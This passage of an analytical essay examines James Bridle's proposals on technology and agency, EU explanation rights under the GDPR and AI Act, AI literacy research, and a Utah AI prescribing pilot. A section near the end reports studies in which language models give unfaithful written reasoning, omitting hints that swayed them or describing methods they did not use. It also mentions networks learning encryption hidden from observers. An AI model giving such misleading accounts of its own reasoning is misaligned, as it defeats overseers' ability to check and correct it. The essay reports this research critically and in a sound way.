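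YouTube took enforcement action after the publicity. Wright reports that it had expanded its rules on endangering children "in the last couple of weeks" and had closed more than 50 channels in the previous week. The timing suggests that the coverage made the company act faster, although nobody can separate Bridle's influence from the newspaper's. In December YouTube also promised regular reports, starting in 2018, on how many videos and comments it removed. These would let outsiders count removals, but not see how its recommendation software chose videos.

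The best-known action by regulators concerned privacy. In September 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle allegations by the US Federal Trade Commission and New York's attorney general that YouTube had collected children's personal data without their parents' consent. YouTube then stopped showing personalised advertisements on videos made for children, which reduced what those videos could earn. It is hard to trace these changes to Bridle's essay, which was about disturbing content rather than privacy.

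In 2021 Bridle called the limits on revenue "woefully insufficient" to protect children, because an automated system had to apply them, and said the limits had also driven many legitimate producers off the platform. Bridle gives no figures for either claim. Their explanation of the failure is stronger. They argue that protecting children properly would mean interfering with recommendations so much that YouTube would have to shrink, and that a company whose business depends on scale will not do that willingly.

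The 2021 essay supports this with the history of *Sesame Street*. In the show's early years, researchers placed a slide projector beside the television and changed the picture every seven and a half seconds. If the children looked away from the programme, the producers rewrote the scene. YouTube uses much the same technique when it measures what holds the attention of billions of people, but the makers of *Sesame Street* had a curriculum and wanted children to learn. The comparison therefore suggests that one remedy is to change who provides children's media and why, although Bridle stops short of proposing a public alternative to YouTube.

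*The Great Distractor* also contains evidence against the hope that education will be enough. B. J. Fogg, a Stanford psychologist who studied how computers persuade people, thought that teaching the public about these techniques was the best defence against their abuse. In 2007 he had 75 students build Facebook apps and gave the highest grades to those whose apps attracted the most users. By the end of term the apps had more than sixteen million users. Tristan Harris, who had taken Fogg's class the year before, later worked at Google, where in 2013 he circulated 141 slides about how technology companies exploit their users' weaknesses. Google made him its first design ethicist, but he left in 2016 without having persuaded managers to change the products. Few people can have understood the problem better than Harris, so his failure counts against the idea that literacy brings power.

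### Manoeuvres instead of solutions

By 2019 Bridle had stopped offering solutions. At the NEXT19 conference in Hamburg that September, they argued that solutionism makes things worse and recommended "manoeuvres" for coping with the situation instead. The organisers' live notes, *James Bridle* (NEXT, 2019), record three.

One is to use existing technology for radically different ends. Bridle's example was again the London couriers who organised their protest through the delivery app. Another is to rethink what technology is for, as happened when two unused American spy satellites were turned to astronomy. The couriers acted against the wishes of the company that owned the app, whereas only the satellites' owner could decide to repurpose them, so an ordinary citizen can hardly copy the second example.

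The last manoeuvre is to make technology visible and understandable. Bridle's example is the kleroterion, a stone slab with rows of slots for citizens' name tickets that the ancient Athenians used to choose jurors and many officials. An official poured black and white balls into a tube at the side, and the colour of each ball that came out decided whether the people in one row would serve. Anyone standing nearby could follow the whole procedure.

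The Athenian lottery machine is the most promising of Bridle's examples because it let spectators check what mattered most, that the draw was fair, without knowing anything about the candidates or the law. But the machine was easy to understand because its job was simple, and the same design would not make a recommendation system understandable. Athens also excluded women, slaves and foreigners from the draw, and watching the draw could not have corrected that.

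### Better machines and who decides

Bridle's second book, *Ways of Being* (2022), is about the intelligence of animals, plants and machines. It is relevant to agency mainly because Bridle calls for computers to be decentralised, non-binary and "unknowing". Bridle explained these conditions to Vaughan-Lee in *An Ecological Technology*.

For Bridle, decentralisation means spreading both the tools of computing and the knowledge of how they work. The model is open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Bridle adds that handing out tools achieves little unless people also learn to use them, and that at a large enough scale every technological problem is political. This is the best of the conditions, but Bridle makes a relevant mistake about networks. They describe the internet as a "scale-free" network in which all the nodes carry roughly equal weight, when in a scale-free network most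 nodes have few connections and a few hubs have an enormous number. This structure is a reason to expect power to concentrate in a few places even when anyone can join, which Bridle agrees has happened on the web.

The case for non-binary machines is weaker. Bridle argues that computers that reduce everything to ones and zeros encourage people to sort the world into rigid categories and rank them. But ones and zeros can represent a shade of grey or a probability to any precision, and a form has only two boxes for gender because its designer chose to offer two.

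Bridle's favourite counterexample is the MONIAC, a machine the size of a large refrigerator that modelled the British economy with water. Users could adjust tax rates by turning valves and watch the water run into buckets for savings and public spending. Bridle values it because a person can stand in front of it and understand it. The machine's clarity has more to do with its transparent pipes than with its being analogue, since a water computer with a million hidden pipes would be as opaque as any data centre.

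"Unknowing" develops the cloudy thinking of *New Dark Age*. An unknowing machine does not treat its own model as complete, and takes in something from outside. Bridle's example is a British lottery computer that drew its random numbers from electrical noise in neon tubes, because a machine that only follows fixed steps cannot produce true randomness. On this reading, unknowing limits what the machine assumes about the world and is compatible with people knowing how the machine works. Bridle muddles this by also telling Vaughan-Lee that knowing is "always a form of control, a form of domination". If that were true, teaching more people how computers work would only extend domination.

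Randomness also connects these machines to Bridle's ideas about who should decide. *Ways of Being* returns to the kleroterion to argue for sortition, the choice of decision-makers by lot. Nobody can buy or campaign for a place filled by lot, and a random draw brings in people with different experience, who may notice what a group of similar experts would miss. In a modern test of the idea, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 brought together 99 people chosen at random to resemble the electorate. It recommended liberalising the law on abortion, and in a referendum in May 2018 about two-thirds of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. Only Parliament could call the referendum, and it could have ignored the assembly's advice.

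Bridle also wants to include other species in political decisions, because people can show solidarity with beings they will never understand. Bees and deer make decisions in groups, as the book describes, but Bridle does not explain to Vaughan-Lee how these animals would take part in human decisions. Bridle is clearer about computers, and in Green Dreamer's *James Bridle* calls them powerful tools that must never be "put in charge".

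### Solar panels and seagrass

In the interview with Vaughan-Lee, Bridle also gives their fullest definition of agency, as knowing where one is, understanding one's own position and capabilities, and being able to change one's own life. Their example is wiring up solar panels, which they began doing because they were distressed by what they had learned about the climate while writing *New Dark Age*. Bridle felt the same expansion of agency as when they first tinkered with computers. They did not think the panels would save anyone, but described the work as psychologically comforting.

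That is honest, but it blurs the definition of agency, because feeling able to change things is different from being able to. A person could have the feeling without changing anything about the electricity company or the climate. Bridle replies that people without the feeling will not try anything, so it has to come first. This is psychologically plausible, but it gives no guidance on which action to try next.

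From about this time Bridle's examples involve more people. They founded Vessel, a collective on the island of Aegina, with the artist Navine G. Dossos. According to Bridle's *The Only Flowering Plant In The Ocean* (2025), Vessel completed a seagrass building in 2022. Creative States' *Vessel Aegina, James Bridle* describes a wider project in which participants build with seagrass, map the meadows where it grows and support no-anchoring zones around the island. Bridle's *Super Kiosk* describes another project, a one-week workshop in which the two artists and a team of architecture students designed and built a kiosk from reclaimed wood. They taught each other to use the tools and gave the kiosk simple solar power and water purification. It also has a small library where visitors can learn how it was made.

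Bridle's method has changed a good deal since Mount Parnassus in 2017, when they wanted to understand the whole machine personally and were frustrated when collaborators wrote the code. At Vessel, the group shares the knowledge, so nobody needs to master everything. The technology is different too. The people who build a kiosk can decide what it is for, while Google owns YouTube however much its critics learn about it. This partly answers the critics who complained that Bridle had nothing to say about ownership, but only for things small enough for a group of artists and students to build.

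Money also limits the work. In 2025 Vessel showed a collectively made installation at the Venice Architecture Biennale, and Dossos (2025) thanked individual donors, two foundations and the artist Hito Steyerl for paying for it, at a time when funds for small grassroots projects were hard to find. The exhibition took the work to a much larger public. It is harder to establish whether Vessel has changed anything for people or seagrass outside the group. Creative States writes warmly of shared responsibility and joy, but gives no figures for the area mapped or protected. There is a stronger case that the 2017 essay, which Bridle wrote alone, affected people who had no part in it.

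Bridle's latest statements about agency are in Vermeulen's *Interview with James Bridle*, published by Bozar, an arts centre in Brussels. The interview is undated but probably dates from late 2025 or early 2026, because its introduction places it three years after *Ways of Being* and announces a visit to Bozar, where Bridle lists a talk in April 2026. Bridle tells Vermeulen that living under systems people don't understand makes them feel helpless, and that this helplessness turns into fear and rage, which has fuelled the far right. Agency is the opposite of this helplessness, and Bridle still holds that people can have it without complete understanding.

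Bridle applies the same reasoning to AI, which they describe as "just quite complicated software". They see the threat in how companies are using the software to gather power, not in the software itself, and say this use does great environmental harm and damages news and academic knowledge. The podcast *James Bridle—Questioning Machine Intelligence with Peter Bauman* (Bauman, 10 April 2026) also lists the consolidation of power and environmental destruction among the effects Bridle thinks AI is having now. This view separates the software too sharply from its use. Bridle gave a better account in 2017, when they told Madsen that learning machines do unexpected things once people release them into the world, and have "a certain degree of their own agency". If so, a well-meaning owner would not be enough to make them safe.

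Bridle gives Vermeulen the example of an earthquake warning system as AI that answers a real need. Researchers attached sensors to sheep and goats in Italian earthquake zones and found that the animals became agitated before earthquakes. Bridle suggests that machine learning could turn this into a warning. To be useful, the system would have to distinguish this agitation from agitation with other causes.

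Bridle also told Vermeulen that they were trying to start an energy community, in which neighbours would build their own renewable power supply and learn how it works as they went. It would be the first of these projects with results that anyone could check on a meter.

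## How far the proposals can guide AI governance

Neighbours who run their own power supply can read the meter and agree on what to do next, but a rule for AI has to work between strangers. It must state who has to do what and for whom, how someone checks that they did it, and what happens if they didn't. Bridle put few of their proposals in that form, and a law for robots comes closest.

### The fourth law of robotics

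In the 1940s the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented three laws for robots: they must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect their own existence, with earlier laws taking priority. In chapter 6 of *New Dark Age*, Bridle adds a fourth, that an intelligent machine "must be able to explain itself to humans", and puts it ahead of the rest. This order makes sense because people who cannot find out why a robot acted will have trouble telling whether it followed the other laws.

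Bridle adds that this law "has already been broken", by people's own design, and that the other three will therefore be broken too. That doesn't follow, because nobody can fully explain AlphaGo's moves, yet it has never injured anyone. Bridle also says that the result of such opacity is "always and inevitably violence", which is too strong for the same reason.

A more basic problem with using the fourth law as a rule is that it places the duty to explain on the machine, which nobody can fine or sue. The law also leaves open what counts as an explanation, who may demand one, and who decides whether it is true.

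### The right to an explanation in European law

European law places the duty on organisations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the two main provisions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. If a decision with serious effects is fully automated, they can also contest it and have a human review it.

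The GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves a gap. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. The rule does not apply if the employee does more than rubber-stamp the recommendation. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

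Article 86 of the EU's AI Act avoids the problem by covering any decision that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain AI systems, whether or not a person was involved. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the person affected can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must provide them. In Austria, the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center has written a manual for the social affairs ministry on how businesses should respond to such requests.

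The right under Article 86 is narrower than Bridle's law. It covers only the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education, policing, migration and access to essential services, with an exception for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Medical software generally falls under a different annex, so a patient whose treatment depends on it would usually have no claim.

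It is unclear when the right in Article 86 of the AI Act starts to apply. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the rules that define high-risk systems and set most duties for them. For Annex III systems, these rules now start on 2 December 2027. The amendments did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so formally the article has applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk do not apply yet.

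The amended Article 111 adds a further obstacle. Systems in use before the December 2027 date are exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Together, these provisions suggest that someone whose loan application fails today has a formal right that they probably cannot enforce. A private lender that installs its software in 2027 and never redesigns it might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. A court could read the provisions differently.

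The Act leaves each member state to set the penalties for breaking Article 86. It still settles most of the questions that the fourth law leaves open. The hardest remaining question is what makes an explanation good enough.

### Explanations that mislead

In a 2025 case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that handing over the algorithm would not adequately explain the decision. It suggested that telling the customer how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

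Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had saved €2,000 more. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that such a statement alone may give the applicant no reliable information about how the system behaves. If the applicant saves €3,000 or opens a current account in the meantime, the system might refuse them again. The paper proposes accompanying the explanation with a card that states how far it holds, for example that the advice is valid for any larger sum as long as the applicant doesn't open an account.

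The same paper examines SHAP, a popular method that splits a model's prediction into a contribution from each piece of input:

f(x) = Φ₁(x) + … + Φ_d(x) + E(f(X))

Here f(x) is the prediction for one person, each Φ is the contribution of one feature, such as age, and the last term is the average prediction. In the paper's example, a doctor uses an AI model to estimate heart disease risk. A chart of the contributions of age for similar patients rises from left to right, so the doctor will naturally conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. But for one patient in the paper, raising the age lowers the predicted risk, because it also changes the contributions of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

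The obvious reading of the doctor's chart is wrong even though every number on it is correct. A duty to explain must therefore be paired with a duty to test what people will conclude from the explanation. Article 13 of the Act will require the makers of high-risk systems to give deployers the information they need to interpret the output, but this duty has been postponed to December 2027 or later.

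*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses the example of credit scoring to argue that these methods fall short of what the law needs. It proposes "justifiable AI", which would supply the legal reasons or evidence for a decision. An applicant who wants to contest a decision may learn that their postcode lowered their score, but they still need to know whether the bank was entitled to use their postcode.

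### Whether machine learning is inscrutable

SHAP and counterfactuals describe how a model's output changes with its input, without examining the model's internal workings. Bridle is pessimistic about understanding those workings, calling AI "ultimately inscrutable" in chapter 6 and saying of machine learning that "we can only adjudicate the results". If that were true, the fourth law would be impossible to satisfy.

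Bridle cites a 2016 experiment in which two Google Brain researchers trained three neural networks named Alice, Bob and Eve. Alice scored points when Bob could read her messages and lost points when Eve could. Alice and Bob developed an encryption method that Eve could not break, and Bridle remarks that what is hidden from Eve "is also hidden from us". This remark described what people knew about the networks at the time, but it gave no reason why people could never learn more.

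The chapter includes an early attempt to examine how a neural network works. Google's DeepDream ran an image-recognition network in reverse to show what its neurons, the small units that make it up, responded to. Bridle explains this purpose, then treats the resulting pictures of dogs and staring eyes as the dreams of a "paranoid machine". The pictures were also evidence that people could find out something about what the network had learned.

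Interpretability researchers have since gone much further. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer, another computed its last digit, 5, and the model combined the two. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

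More recent work suggests that individual neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the standard view that each neuron mixes unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic also found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

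The description "ultimately inscrutable" now looks wrong, or at least premature. But knowing what each neuron does is not enough to explain why a model turned down a particular applicant, because each answer depends on many neurons acting together. A lender could not yet comply with Article 86 by providing a list of neurons as its explanation.

Asking a model to explain its answer is a shortcut that sometimes produces a false account. This also applies to the reasoning that modern language models can write out before they answer, even though it appears to be exactly what Bridle's law requires. After adding 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had carried the one, as children learn to do at school, although the researchers had seen it use a different method.

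In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether AI models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

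Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), found a similar fault without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was bigger than another, then asked the question the other way round. Some models answered yes both times and gave a plausible argument for each answer. The rate ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The low rate is encouraging, but the same Claude model did badly on the test with hints, so a good result on one test does not guarantee faithful reasoning on another. These models are old by now, and newer ones may do better or worse.

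A machine could therefore satisfy the wording of the fourth law with a fluent but false explanation. A usable version of the law would require someone other than the machine to check the explanation against what happened inside it. Interpretability is the most promising way to do this, so it is odd that Bridle instead looks for insight, in the chapter, from playing alongside the machine.

### AI literacy in law and at school

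The AI Act also contains a requirement related to systemic literacy, Bridle's term for a wider understanding of where systems come from and what they do. Article 4 originally required the makers and deployers of AI systems to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since the July amendments, they need only take measures "to support the development" of that literacy, and are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level in any individual.

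This makes the duty hard to breach. A company that gave its staff a short course could probably claim to have complied even if they learned little. The Commission will publish practical examples, and a board of national representatives will recommend common objectives, but neither will set a binding standard for judging whether a company has complied.

Article 4 requires companies to consider the context in which staff will use a system and the people on whom they will use it, which covers part of what Bridle means by consequences. It does not require companies to train those people, although the Act's definition of AI literacy includes them. It also does not require staff to ask any of Bridle's questions about a system's origins, designers and purposes. It does not mention criticism either, so an employee could complete the training and still have no way to object to the system.

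The OECD and the European Commission go further in their AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools, and the amended Act's preamble names it as a possible guide. The May 2025 draft lists 22 competences under four headings: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. Pupils learn to describe a model's purpose, intended users and limitations, explain how AI can amplify bias, and describe AI's use of energy and natural resources. They also learn that AI systems reflect the choices of the people who build them.

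The framework includes Bridle's questions about designers, purpose and consequences, and some of the criticism. It has much less on where systems came from, who profits from them, and how a citizen might get one changed or withdrawn. Pupils do practise deciding whether to use AI for a task, but people seldom get to decide whether their landlord or employer uses it.

The evidence that AI literacy improves judgement is weak. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru randomly chose some final-year high school students to read a short lesson on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They accepted the wrong suggestions 52.1 per cent of the time, and the lesson did not significantly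 reduce this. But students who had read it ignored more of the correct suggestions, so it apparently made them more suspicious without helping them tell good advice from bad.

In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with AI help. The participants scored three points above a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four points. Those with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately, and a second study with 452 people replicated the findings. The link between literacy and accuracy is a correlation, so it doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident, but it suggests that an employer shouldn't treat a technically literate employee's confidence as evidence that the employee has checked the output.

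Literacy may affect whether people want to use AI. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel used data from several countries and six further studies. They found that people who knew less about AI were usually keener on it, because it seemed more magical. This supports Bridle's view that mystery benefits sellers, but people who are less impressed by a product don't necessarily judge it well.

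These studies mostly concern knowledge of how AI works and how to use it, which Bridle already thought insufficient. They do not directly test systemic literacy, and a course built around Bridle's questions might do better. But they are a good reason not to treat a trained employee as a substitute for a safe system, which was the point of Bridle's remark about plumbing.

### An AI that prescribes acne treatment

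A pilot in Utah shows how Bridle's questions can help with a real decision. On 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

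Before the acne pilot, Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Renewing a doctor's prescription is a smaller step than issuing a new one, and approving AI renewals made it easier to imagine letting AI issue new prescriptions. Somebody who asks Bridle's question of where a system came from will also want to know what the acne pilot is meant to prepare for, and whether the evidence from a mild skin cream would justify it.

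The purpose is easy to defend. Acne is common, seeing a doctor takes time and money, and the treatments on the list are among the less dangerous ones. But the company's interests only partly overlap with the patients'. It gains from treating more people with less of a doctor's time, and the plan reduces the doctor's work as the number of patients grows. That reduction is reasonable if the AI is doing well, but the number of patients doesn't measure that.

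Bridle's insistence on the links between systems is also useful, because the AI depends on what patients tell it, including whether they are pregnant or already use another treatment. It also depends on somebody noticing if a reaction sends them to a different clinic. If it judges photographs too, the Nikon camera that misread open eyes is a reason to check whether the developers tested the AI on dark skin, where inflammation can look different.

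The questions do not determine whether 100 and 500 are the right thresholds, though statistics helps a little. If doctors found no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 500 patients without a serious error, the limit would be about 0.6 per cent, or one patient in 170. These limits assume that the doctors notice every error and that later patients resemble earlier ones. Somebody still has to judge whether one in 170 is acceptable, which depends on how the errors affect people.

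The size of the weekly sample matters just as much. Suppose one prescription in a hundred is wrong and a doctor checks 20 a week. The doctor has only about an 18 per cent chance of finding an error in a given week, so the fault could easily go unnoticed for a month.

Bridle's other proposals help even less with the details. Guardianship supports continued checking, which the weekly sample provides in a modest form. Cooperation between people and machines describes the first stage, when the doctor can refuse a prescription, better than the last, when most patients have their cream before any doctor reviews the case. Cloudy thinking would keep everyone alert to what the first 500 cases did not reveal. None of these proposals determines who may stop the pilot, on what evidence, or whether the company, the doctor or the state pays if a patient is harmed. Bridle's later interest in choosing decision-makers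 by lot at least suggests a procedure. A panel of randomly chosen residents could set the acceptable error rate with expert advice, but it would still need the legal power to make its decision binding.

### A way of thinking or a statute

Bridle could fairly reply that they never offered a statute. In Chapter 6, Bridle describes the fourth law as an ethic, not an order to the machine, and an artist who writes about how people think about technology has no duty to draft penalty clauses. Bridle also begins with the history of the cloud symbol, which few lawyers who draft such clauses would have thought to do.

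The reply works better for systemic literacy than for the fourth law. Questions can be useful without being enforceable, but Bridle worded the fourth law as something that machines "must" do, then used its breach to predict that the other laws would fail. Bridle also wrote that YouTube's owners had an absolute responsibility to deal with violent children's videos. That is a claim about duty, so readers can reasonably ask what should happen if the owners ignore it.

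Bridle's questions, such as whom a system serves, can also be asked of the rules themselves. The European Parliament and Council justify weakening Article 4 in the preamble to the amendments, where they say the old duty created an additional compliance burden, "particularly for smaller enterprises". In the same preamble, they call AI literacy a strategic priority, regardless of legal obligations or penalties. The change makes compliance easier for companies, and even the old duty provided no literacy training for the people whose applications those companies' software will sort.
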